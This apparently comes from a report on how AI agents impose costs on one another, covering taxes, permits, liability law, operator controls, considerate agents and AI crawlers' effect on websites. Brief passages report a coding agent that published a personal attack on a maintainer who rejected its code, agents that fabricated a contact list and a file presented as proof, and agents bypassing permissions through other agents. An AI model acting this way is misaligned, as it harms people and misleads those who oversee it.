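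To find a charge between 2 and 4, the planner has to know what the second and third units are worth to A, as well as B's losses, which determine whether 2 units is the efficient level. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, thought the correct tax was usually too hard to work out, so they suggested that the authority choose an acceptable level of pollution and adjust the tax until polluters meet it. A server's operator could do this by raising its price until delays become tolerable. The senders that value their requests least would cut back first, so the operator would reach its target with little loss of value, though the target might be wrong.

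*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) argues that a planner needs exactly the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, although economists often say that prices require less. A planner that knows everything gets the same result with either. The results differ only when the planner is uncertain, because the quantity can vary under a fixed price but not under a fixed limit.

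Suppose A's traffic can take any value *x*. One more unit is then worth *a* − *gx* to A and does *hx* of harm to B. Quiet days, when *a* is 36, and busy days, when *a* is 44, are equally likely, and the planner has to set its rule before it knows which kind of day it is. The table compares a case where the harm from each extra unit rises steeply (*g* = 1, *h* = 3) with one where A's gain from each extra unit falls steeply (*g* = 3, *h* = 1).

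| | Harm rises steeply | A's gain falls steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient traffic, quiet and busy days | 9 and 11 | 9 and 11 |
| Traffic under the best limit | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Best flat charge per unit | 30 | 10 |
| Traffic under that charge | 6 and 14 | 8.7 and 11.3 |
| Average surplus lost under the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Average surplus lost under the charge | 18 | 0.2 |

With straight-line gains and harms like these, and as long as A sends some traffic on both kinds of day, the average advantage of the charge over the limit is

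σ²(*g* − *h*) / (2*g*²)

where σ² is the variance of *a*, here 16. The limit is better when *h* is larger than *g*. A server close to crashing fits this case, because a few extra requests do great harm, and a charge that is slightly too low may let in far too many. Weitzman's own example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering the flights directly may be wasteful, but naming a price and hoping that the right number of planes turns up could be a disaster. According to Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, the same comparison of slopes tells each authority what to use when several of them regulate separately and their pollution crosses borders, if their uncertainties are independent. That might also cover operators of linked servers.

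Kaplow and Shavell (2002) point out in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that Weitzman's rule depends on a flat charge. A planner could instead charge for each unit according to the harm it does. In the steep-harm case, the charge for the next unit would be 3*x*, and A would send 9 on quiet days and 11 on busy ones, the efficient amount each time. On the original server, the planner would charge 2 for the first unit, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. The planner would need to know only B's losses, and could charge the expected harm if unsure of them.

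Weitzman considered such schedules but set them aside as expensive to draw up and hard to understand. This objection is weak for software, since a server can quote a different price for every request. He also noted that the choice between prices and limits doesn't matter if the planner can adjust its rule continually and everyone responds immediately. Agents on a server come closer to meeting these conditions than factories do.

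The case for a schedule is weaker when many agents share the server, because the harm from one more request then depends on all the agents' traffic, which no agent knows when it decides what to send. Kaplow and Shavell concede that taxes cannot reach the ideal result in this situation, but they still expect taxes to do better than fixed quotas, because each firm responds to a tax using what it knows about its own costs.

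### A planner that learns the tax

Hua and colleagues tried to avoid the information problem by having the planner learn the tax through trial and error. Their method, LOPT (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax), first appeared in 2023, and they later revised it. The planner is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. At every step it observes the whole state of the game and every agent's action, and in the experiments also every agent's reward. It then sets a tax rate θᵢ on each agent's reward and decides what share δᵢ of the proceeds each agent receives:

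Fᵢ = −θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ

Here rᵢ is agent i's ordinary reward and Fᵢ is the change the planner makes to it. For example, if a harvester earns 1 for an apple and the planner taxes it at 60%, the harvester keeps 0.4 and the planner can pass 0.6 to an agent that cleaned the river. The planner can also save revenue for later in a "bank". The agents learn from their rewards after tax, while the planner's reward is the sum of everyone's rewards before tax. The planner's training also penalises a gap between total taxes and total allowances.

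The first test was Escape Room, in which an agent earns 10 for opening a door but can open it only while enough others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for any other move, so a selfish agent stays where it is or waits at the door. With two agents, one must pull the lever, and the best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three, two must pull it, and the best total is 8. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) LOPT quickly reached the optimum in both versions, and the agents escaped in a single step. The planner taxed the agent at the door and paid those at the lever.

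Ordinary selfish learners failed completely. Those that could reward each other did better but were erratic. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn how to reward one another, came close to the optimum but was less stable, because agents sometimes abandoned the lever.

The second test was Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if an agent cleans up waste, which earns no reward. Each episode began with plenty of waste and no apples. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best possible total on both a 7 × 7 map and a 10 × 10 map. Most of the rival methods did about as well on the small map, so it was not a demanding test. On the larger map, which had stricter conditions for growing apples, agents that dislike inequality and both versions of agents that can give rewards did badly. LIO failed on both maps once agents could turn around, which its original tests had not allowed.

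Hua and colleagues then ran five agents on an 18 × 25 map for 1,000 steps per episode. They compared LOPT with three methods that had done better on the larger two-agent map: PPO, a standard learning algorithm for selfish agents, and two methods that add rewards for influencing other agents or for curiosity about them. LOPT still worked at this size. In one episode that they describe in detail, one agent cleaned full time, two harvested full time and two did some of each. The harvesters paid heavy taxes and the cleaner received large allowances, while the part-timers received allowances when they cleaned and paid taxes when they picked apples. Nobody had assigned these roles, although one episode is too few to tell how regularly they emerge.

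None of the rivals had a central planner that could see everything, so these comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from learning a tax and how much from central information. A useful further test would give the same information to a simple fixed rule, such as a flat tax on apples that pays for cleaning.

### Correcting the formula

The paper derives its tax from a formula with the wrong sign. The paper measures an externality as the total reward lost when one agent departs from the jointly best actions. This loss is positive whenever the departure does damage, and the formula adds it to the departing agent's reward, so an agent would receive more for doing more damage. A condition in the paper's proof requires departures to bring the agent less reward after the adjustment, so the formula should have subtracted something.

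Simply changing the plus to a minus is not quite enough, however. An agent should pay for the harm it does to others, and the fall in the total is smaller than that harm because it includes the agent's own gain. The correct adjusted reward is

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ(*a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [rⱼ(*a*) − rⱼ(*a*\*)] = W(*a*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(*a*\*)

where *a*\* is the jointly best set of actions, *a* is the same set except for agent i's choice, and W is the total reward. The last sum does not depend on what agent i does, so the agent does best for itself by making W as large as possible. The table applies all three versions to A on the server.

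| Units A sends | A's gain | Total loss added, as printed | Total loss subtracted | A pays for B's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

The printed version would encourage A to send 3 units. Both corrections lead A to send 2, but subtracting the total loss doesn't always work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator raises its own payoff from −1 to 0 and lowers the other's from −1 to −3. The total falls by 1, so subtracting that amount leaves the defector with −1, the same as it would get by cooperating. Charging it 2 for the harm to the other agent leaves it with −2, so it prefers to cooperate.

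The error probably did not affect the experiments. The planner learns its rates by trial and error, so it never uses the faulty formula, and the version it does use deducts the tax correctly.

The planner's rates also do not measure anyone's externality, though Hua and colleagues present them as if they do. Their theorem shows only that the learned tax is "qualitatively" equivalent to the ideal one, and it leaves out the influence that agents have on each other while they learn. A planner rewarded for total welfare gets the same reward from any tax that produces the right behaviour. On the server, a charge of 2.1 would earn it the same reward as a charge of 3.9.

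### What LOPT takes for granted

LOPT's planner observes everything, including each agent's reward. This is easy to arrange in a game but much harder when agents work for different principals. A server can count A's requests, but only A's principal knows what they are worth, and a tax on reported gains would give that principal a reason to underreport them. The operator could instead tax requests, using the delays in its own logs to estimate the harm. This would be Kaplow and Shavell's schedule, which the operator can set without learning A's gains.

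The planner can also rewrite the rewards from which agents learn. In practice, a planner can usually only bill the agent's principal, which affects the agent's behaviour only if the principal or developer has made the agent take costs into account. The agent may also be able to move to a server that charges nothing. LOPT's agents can neither leave nor refuse the tax, whereas Molina Concha and colleagues' planner had to offer cleaners enough to get them to join.

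Learning the tax on live systems would also cost real principals money, because the planner has to try bad taxes to find good ones. An agent that knew the planner was experimenting could act as if high charges had no effect on it, in the hope that the planner would lower them, much as A could hold out for a higher price against BELGIC.

LOPT's planner is meant to maximize everyone's total reward, whereas a server's owner is more likely to want revenue. The two aims coincide in the standard example, since the owner would earn most by charging just under 4, and A would then send 2 units. But suppose the first unit were worth 9 to A instead of 6. The owner would then earn more by charging just under 9 and selling only one unit, and the joint surplus would be 7 instead of 8.

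Even a well-meaning planner has to add up rewards that may not be in the same units. If A's developer multiplied all of A's rewards by ten for a technical reason, the planner would treat A's interests as ten times as important. Measuring rewards in money avoids this problem for commercial agents, but it gives more weight to principals who can afford to pay more.

### Taxes and permits proposed for AI

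By 2026 politicians and researchers had proposed many taxes on AI. Most address problems other than the effects of agents on one another. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys these taxes and distinguishes three purposes: discouraging harmful activity, redistributing gains and losses, and paying for oversight. Other proposals, such as *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), would use tradable permits.

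| Proposal | What it would charge for or limit | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's sovereign wealth fund bill | Large AI companies' stock, once | Sharing AI's gains |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | Money for workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| Virginia's data-centre tax, which lawmakers have approved | Electricity use | Data centres' energy use, and revenue |
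| Automation tax | Replacing workers with AI | Spending lost when workers lose their jobs |
| Token tax | Text and other output that AI companies sell | Revenue, and less wasteful use |
| AI cap-and-trade | Power used to run models for customers | Energy use, and smaller firms' access to AI |

Several of these are Pigouvian in purpose, because data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity bills and an employer that automates does not bear the wider costs of unemployment. None of them, however, depends on what one agent does to another. The token tax comes closest, since agents that produce less output will usually send fewer requests. But it would charge the same for a request to an idle server as for one that delays a hundred others, and it would barely tax a harmful action that takes few tokens, such as cancelling a stranger's booking.

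Electricity use is at least easy to measure, because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen note that separating AI's share from other computing is much harder, and that companies may move to places with lower taxes. Bornstein and Bedi object similarly to an earlier proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, and add that the charge would penalise those that run on clean power.

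Under their own scheme, a public authority would give each large AI company free allowances for the power it uses to serve customers. A company that needed fewer could sell the rest or save them for later years. The number would depend on the company's output, a benchmark for efficient power use and an adjustment factor. They model a company that gets better results from more computation, *x*, but with diminishing returns: its loss from imperfect results is 1/*x*ᵏ. If computation costs *a* per unit and permits trade at *b*, the company chooses

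*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

The permit price has the same effect as a tax of *b*. With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the company cuts its computation from 1 to 0.5.

The proof assumes a fixed permit price and a fixed allowance, and the scheme may provide neither. Bornstein and Bedi propose to measure a company's output by how much computation it uses, so a company that used more this year could receive more allowances later, which would offset part of the permit price. The scheme would reward companies for using less power per calculation, but it would not firmly cap the number of calculations. It is also not meant to address where the resulting traffic goes.

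Permits could deal with harm between agents if they covered the harmful activity. Suppose agent A's requests to a server harm agent B, and the server's operator sells three permits, each allowing one unit of requests. The third permit is worth 2 to A and 5 to B, so B would buy it and leave it unused. The second is worth 4 to A and only 3 to B, so A would keep sending 2 units. The operator would not have to know these values. If the traffic harmed twenty agents, though, each would prefer that another agent buy the third permit, and the operator would have to set a lower total itself. Some websites already charge AI crawlers for access, which puts a price much closer to the harm than a tax on electricity does.

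## Rules, liability and common control

The operator of the shared server can also refuse any request that agent A sends after its second unit, instead of charging a price. A then stops at the efficient level without any billing or bargaining. Platform operators build such rules into software as rate limits, which cap how often an agent may act; permissions, which list what it may do; and outright prohibitions.

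Rules in software can be unusually easy to enforce, as long as the action has to pass through something the operator controls. For example, an operator can block an agent's request at the server, whereas a speed limit doesn't physically prevent a driver from speeding.

### When a crude rule beats an exact price

An operator that charges for harm has to measure it, send bills and settle disputes. Suppose this costs 1.5 on the shared server, while a limit costs almost nothing. An exact charge then leaves 3.5 of the joint surplus of 5. A limit of 2 units leaves all of it, and a mistaken limit of 1 unit still leaves 4. But a mistaken limit of 3 units would change nothing and leave only 2, so a limit is better than an exact charge only if it is set roughly right.

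Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, consider a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The state could tax the sale by the amount of harm to the neighbours. But if there are so many neighbours that nobody would ever pay it, a ban has the same result and saves the effort of calculating the tax. Similarly, an AI agent might call an ambulance dispatch line to ask about waiting times. The answer may be worth a few cents to its user, while tying up the line could cause a death. Any sensible price would stop all such calls, so the operator of the line may as well block them.

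A price also lets anyone who pays it go ahead. That is acceptable when the harm is a delayed computing job, because money can make up for the delay. It is much less acceptable when the harm would kill the victim or exceed the assets of the agent's owner. Calabresi and Melamed add a third case, harms that can only be valued arbitrarily, such as the distress people feel when others sell themselves into slavery. The state must then either ignore the harm or forbid the transaction.

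Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, collect many rules of this kind. They do not prescribe any of them, because the right choice depends on what the agents do and how much damage they could cause. Their options include:

- caps on how many sub-agents may run at once and how many requests they may send;
- a time limit after which an agent shuts down unless someone renews it;
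- narrower permissions each time one agent delegates a task to another;
- human approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment.

Another suggestion is to approve low-risk, reversible actions automatically and keep human review for the rest. This fits the economic argument quite well, since reversible harms are usually the ones that money can repair.

An agent can get around its permissions by acting through another agent. For example, an agent without permission to make payments can ask one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the principal's authority at every privileged action, not just at the start of a task. Human approval can also fail, because people who face a constant stream of requests start to approve them by reflex.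 An organisation can cap each reviewer's workload and insert known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Three ways to protect an entitlement

The law has to decide who holds an entitlement, but Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that it also has to decide how to protect it. They distinguished three ways:

- **Property rule:** Anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. B has this protection if A may send nothing without B's consent.
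- **Liability rule:** Others may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value that an outsider sets. A may then slow B's jobs, but a court or the server's operator decides what A owes.
- **Inalienability:** The holder may not sell the entitlement, at least under some conditions. A hospital's agent might control access to patients' records without any power to sell it, whatever another agent offers.

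The same thing can have all three protections. A buyer needs the owner's consent to acquire a house, the government can take it for a public project and pay compensation, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

Coasean bargaining usually starts from a property rule. Under this rule, A would have to negotiate with B and pay between 5 and 10 to send 2 units on the server. Under a liability rule, A pays B's actual loss, which is 2 for one unit, 5 for two and 10 for three. After paying, A keeps 4, 5 or 2, so it sends 2 units without negotiation. B breaks even and A gets the whole joint surplus. The court can make fairly large errors in estimating B's loss without changing how much A sends, since A still sends 2 units if it has to pay anything between 40% and 133% of that loss.

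A liability rule can also overcome holdout. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, 1,000 people own equal plots in a tract called Guidacres and value them at $8,000 each. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park, so the park would cost $8 million and be worth $10 million. If enough owners demand more than $10,000, the park won't be built. A liability rule can avoid this by letting the town take the land and pay an assessed price.

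The assessed price may be too low for some owners, since courts generally award what land is worth "objectively" and ignore an owner's attachment to it. In the noise example, a court would also have to choose between the $7.12 the household would accept and the $2.87 it would pay.

Accidents are an even harder case for bargaining. Under a property rule, a driver would need advance consent from everyone the car might hit. An agent that may cancel a stranger's booking by mistake is in the same position, because nobody knows beforehand who the stranger will be. After the mistake, there is one victim with one loss. An owner who expects to pay for such losses has a reason to prevent them, even without negotiating with anybody.

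Liability works only if victims notice the harm and can trace it to the agent. If B recovers its loss one time in five, A expects to pay 20% of the harm, which is less than the 40% needed to deter the third unit. A then sends 3 units, as it would with no liability.

### Several causes, and owners who cannot pay

A division of responsibility among joint causes can look fair and still give the wrong incentives. Suppose any one of ten companies could prevent a harm of 100 by spending 20 on a check. If the court divides the damages equally, each company expects to pay 10, so none of them spends 20.

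Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full 100 from any one of the companies. This protects the victim if the others are bankrupt, but the company that pays can usually recover part of the money from the rest, so each company again bears only a small share of the cost. The incentive to prevent the harm is better if the whole cost falls on the company that can prevent it most cheaply.

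A court often won't know which company that is. Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting the cost on whoever can most easily correct the court's mistake by paying the right party to take precautions. For AI agents, this could be the model's developer, which already has contracts with the businesses that deploy its models. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies Coase's reasoning to developers and users, who can divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable. But such a contract doesn't ensure that an injured outsider is compensated, because the party that owes the money may not have it.

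Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $4,000 would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But an owner with only $100,000 can't pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard saves this owner only $500 on average, and the owner won't buy it. The law could require insurance, and the insurer would charge more for an agent without the safeguard. Alternatively, the law could make a wealthier developer share the liability.

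Neither solution covers a disaster too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that existing tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, does not adequately deter very large harms. It still favours liability for AI, on the grounds that the harms should be fairly traceable to particular systems and companies. Harms seem less traceable when many agents cause them together.

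### The law in late 2026

Much of the legal dispute is about whether an agent is more like a product or a service. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States, makers of defective products usually face strict liability, meaning they pay even if they were careful. For services, courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. A business that uses an agent could be negligent in choosing or supervising it. The business could also be liable for the agent's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's.

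Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that the law does not settle how to divide the blame. Srinivasan (2026) adds that the law assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and calls for mandatory systems to trace what agents do.

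Yao proposes identifying where an agent departed from the task its user authorised, using the log of their interaction as the main evidence. In one of his cases, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent then reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator had not read the post but had given the agent broad freedom to write code and blog, so it is not obvious how much of the blame belongs to the agent's developer.

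The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for making AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts doubt existing law is adequate for this. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no one would be legally responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees important gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

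Two proposals in Congress differ on whether taking reasonable care should protect AI developers from liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for not taking reasonable steps to restrict what their models can hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's draft would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, but it would also make them pay for some harms that a careless user could have prevented at lower cost.

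The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, so it would do little for a business whose jobs run slowly because of someone else's agent.

European courts can also use older law. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues more generally that AI fits traditional liability law better than most people assume. He may be right about cases with one agent and one identifiable victim, but cases in which agents from several companies interact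 are harder.

### One operator for all the agents

If a single operator runs both A and B, it counts A's gain and B's loss as its own and chooses 2 units. It doesn't need a price, a contract or a court. Coase gave a similar explanation for why firms exist in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Finding out prices and negotiating a contract for every exchange costs money, so people often save money by working under one employer's direction. A firm grows until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

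Common ownership does not remove the externality if the operator still rewards each agent only for its own work, because agent A has the same reason as before to send a third unit. Running the same model everywhere does not remove it either. The four agents that drained the shared energy reserve were copies of one model, but each had instructions to keep its own service going.

Reid and colleagues call the arrangement "singular governance" and distinguish it from two others. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules, as on a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact under no common authority. Under singular governance, an organisation can impose every control itself, whereas on the open internet it can control only its own agents and depends on others for the rest. Reid and colleagues also warn that an organisation may wrongly think it has singular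 governance when a customer is using an agent too.

An operator that controls all the agents has a reason to prevent them from harming one another, but may not be able to. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, each spending more than eight hours, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

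An operator that uses one model throughout may find such errors harder to catch. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using different models helps, but the agents in the AI Village already ran on different models.

Central control can also waste local knowledge. Suppose that today A's third unit is worth 7 instead of 2 because its user has an urgent deadline. Sending 3 units would now bring a joint surplus of 7, but an operator that doesn't know about the deadline holds A to 2 units and gets 5. If both agents aim to maximize the joint surplus, A has no reason to lie about the deadline, so the operator can ask. But with thousands of agents and conditions that change by the second, the operator may not be able to use all the answers. Coase thought firms stop growing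 partly because managers use resources less well as they have more to direct.

Common control may leave outsiders worse off. An operator that owned both A and B would send A's third unit to the public library's server, because it does not bear the library's loss. And if one company owned both sellers in the earlier pricing example, it would charge the collusive price of $6 without any agreement. Common control internalises the harm that competitors do to each other by cutting prices, but buyers benefit from those lower prices. A large operator also has more power over everyone who depends on it, and a single bad instruction can reach all its agents at once.

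### Agents that count other people's losses

A developer can instead make an agent care about its effects on others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did this for reinforcement learning by changing the agent's reward to

r(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = α₁ r₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(*s*′)

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state *s*′. V(*s*′) is the future reward that others could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that V describes them correctly. The sum runs over all possibilities the agent considers, and γ discounts the future. The agent receives the second term only when it finishes its task. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. If α₂ = 0, the agent is purely selfish.

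They tested the idea in a simple grid world where two agents each needed the only key to a factory. In this test both agents acted at the same time, so the caring agent received a share α₂ of the other's reward at every step instead of at the end. The other agent followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the other agent | Caring agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
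| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish agent leaves with the key. Returning it costs 1 and saves the other agent 90, so an agent that gives even a very small weight to the other's costs will return it. An agent that gives those costs a weight above 1, more than it gives its own, also lets the other use the key first, which shifts a cost of 8 to itself without reducing the total.

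On the shared server, A would send 2 units if it gave B's losses any weight between 0.4 and 1.33. This is the same range as for damages, since a weight of 0.4 affects A's choice exactly as paying 40% of B's loss would. Unlike damages, however, the weight does not compensate B.

The method needs a realistic estimate of what others value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to show how an agent could get one. Different agents' rewards may also be on different scales. In some settings the original formula gives an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others applies only at the end. A developer could also set α₂ below zero and produce an agent that tries to hurt people. *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), by some of the same researchers, extends the approach to changes in what others know or believe, such as when a robot moves a tool and the tool's owner looks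 for it in the old place.

Concern for others conflicts with loyalty to a principal. If A sends 2 units out of consideration for B, A's principal loses 2 and gets nothing in return. All the principals on a server might be better off if every agent were considerate, but each would do better still if its own agent were the only selfish one. Developers that compete for customers may therefore have trouble keeping the weight on others' interests high unless a law or the platform requires it.

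Other agents can also exploit an agent's concern for their losses. Suppose A gives B's losses full weight and B claims they are twice their true size. A then sends only 1 unit, and the joint surplus falls from 5 to 4. B gains 3 from the lie and A loses 4.

Human professions mostly handle this conflict with prohibitions. A lawyer may not lie to a court, but otherwise does not have to weigh the other side's losses against the client's. A client can learn these limits before hiring the lawyer, whereas if an agent weighs other people's welfare in general, that could affect any decision it makes. An agent that refuses to reserve every table in town, and tells its user so, is probably easier to trust than one that quietly books a worse table to benefit other diners.

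## AI crawlers and websites as a working case

Website operators have tried most of these remedies on AI crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk to train AI models or answer questions. Fetching a page costs the crawler's owner very little. The site pays for the bandwidth and computing, and it may also lose readers who get their answers from the AI.

### What the crawlers cost

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting images for AI models (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, 2025). Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers and fetches the rest from a core data centre, which costs more. People tend to read the same pages, while crawlers read everything,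 so bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. By these figures, a bot's page view causes at least 3.4 times as much of the expensive traffic as a person's.

The extra load also leaves less room for surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. People caused that surge, but crawlers had already taken up some of the spare capacity.

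Some of this traffic benefits nobody. Cloudflare estimates that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots re-fetches pages that have not changed. The company handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and sells tools for controlling bots. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* describes a Cloudflare research programme to tell crawlers which pages have changed. This part of the problem is closer to a coordination problem than a conflict, since skipping an unchanged page saves both the crawler and the website money.

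Websites also lose readers, which is a different kind of harm. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time, about half as often as people who saw no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Readers get answers sooner, which partly offsets the site's loss. But much as in the hold-up problem, a site that earns nothing from its articles may stop publishing them, and then readers and AI companies lose too.

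By September 2026, AI bots made up 13% of all web traffic, and their visits had risen by more than 60% in a year, according to data from the firm 51Degrees reported in Benjamin (2026), *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*. Training crawlers still produce most AI traffic, but traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms is growing much faster. Fortune (2026) cites a security firm's estimate that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, presumably from a very low base.

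A browsing agent has a stronger claim to access a page than a crawler does. It opens the page to fulfill a user's request, and the user could have opened the same page in a browser. A single visit also puts about as much load on the server as a person's would. The site still loses the ad views it would have gotten from a person, because an agent does not look at advertisements.

### A file that asks crawlers to stay away

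Web servers normally answer every request, so crawlers hold the entitlement by default. Since 1994, site owners have been able to object by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that each named bot should avoid and may specify how long bots should wait between requests. The file is a norm, which makes it a non-market remedy. Owners can easily use it to state what they want, but nothing forces crawlers to comply.

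Many site owners have not used robots.txt against AI. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of sites banned AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% banned all bots, while 58% had no robots.txt file or took no position on AI. Zyte sells web scraping, so it has an interest in showing that most sites are open.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled test of compliance. The researchers changed the robots.txt file on one busy university site every two weeks. They first allowed bots almost everywhere, then asked them to wait 30 seconds between requests, then allowed most bots into only one folder, and finally told most bots to stay out. The table shows how much of each bot's activity complied.

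| Bot | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user requests) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Browsers run by unnamed programs | 4% | 28% | 1% |
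| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Compliance with the 30-second delay was high partly because many bots already waited that long between requests before the rule was introduced. The averages also give more weight to bots that made more requests, so bots that obey a ban count for little. At the university's request, the test excluded Googlebot and Bing's crawler from the stricter rules, so it cannot show whether they would have obeyed them.

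Under the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file, so they did not see the rules. The table also identifies bots by the names they give themselves. Kim and colleagues found signs that some bots use the name of a more respectable one, so a low score may partly reflect impostors. A norm of this kind probably works best on companies with a reputation to protect. The unnamed programs had no such reputation and ignored the ban almost completely.

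Compliance seems to have worsened since. TollBit, which sells a paywall for bots, reported in its *State of the AI Bots* that 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. The figure was 30% by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday.

Part of the disagreement is over whether robots.txt applies to agents at all. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey the file, and it now says in its documentation that the rules may not apply because a user started the visit. Perplexity and Google take the same view of their own user-directed bots, while Anthropic has all of its bots follow the file. PPC Land reported in *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts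 each of these visits as a violation, but on OpenAI's view the site owners never had the right to forbid them.

### Blocking crawlers at the server

A site can block a crawler's requests instead of asking it to stay away. Blocking, also a non-market remedy, gives the site's entitlement some force. In July 2025, Cloudflare became the first internet infrastructure company to block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or paid (Cloudflare, 2025). This reversed the starting position for its new customers, who no longer had to do anything to keep crawlers out.

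A server can block only crawlers it can recognise. Banning a bot's network addresses is crude because its operator can switch to others, and some bots pose as human visitors. Website operators have therefore begun to reward crawlers for identifying themselves. In March 2026 Wikimedia announced limits on requests to its APIs, the interfaces it provides for software. About 33% of those requests came from unidentified senders. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) sets low limits for anonymous senders and higher ones for those that identify themselves.

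Blocking can also hurt the site. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that used robots.txt to ban AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The choice is hardest with Google, Apple and Microsoft, which each use one crawler for both search and AI training. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement of new controls, Lee and Becker call this a "Faustian bargain" for small sites, which must let AI companies train on their pages or risk disappearing from search.

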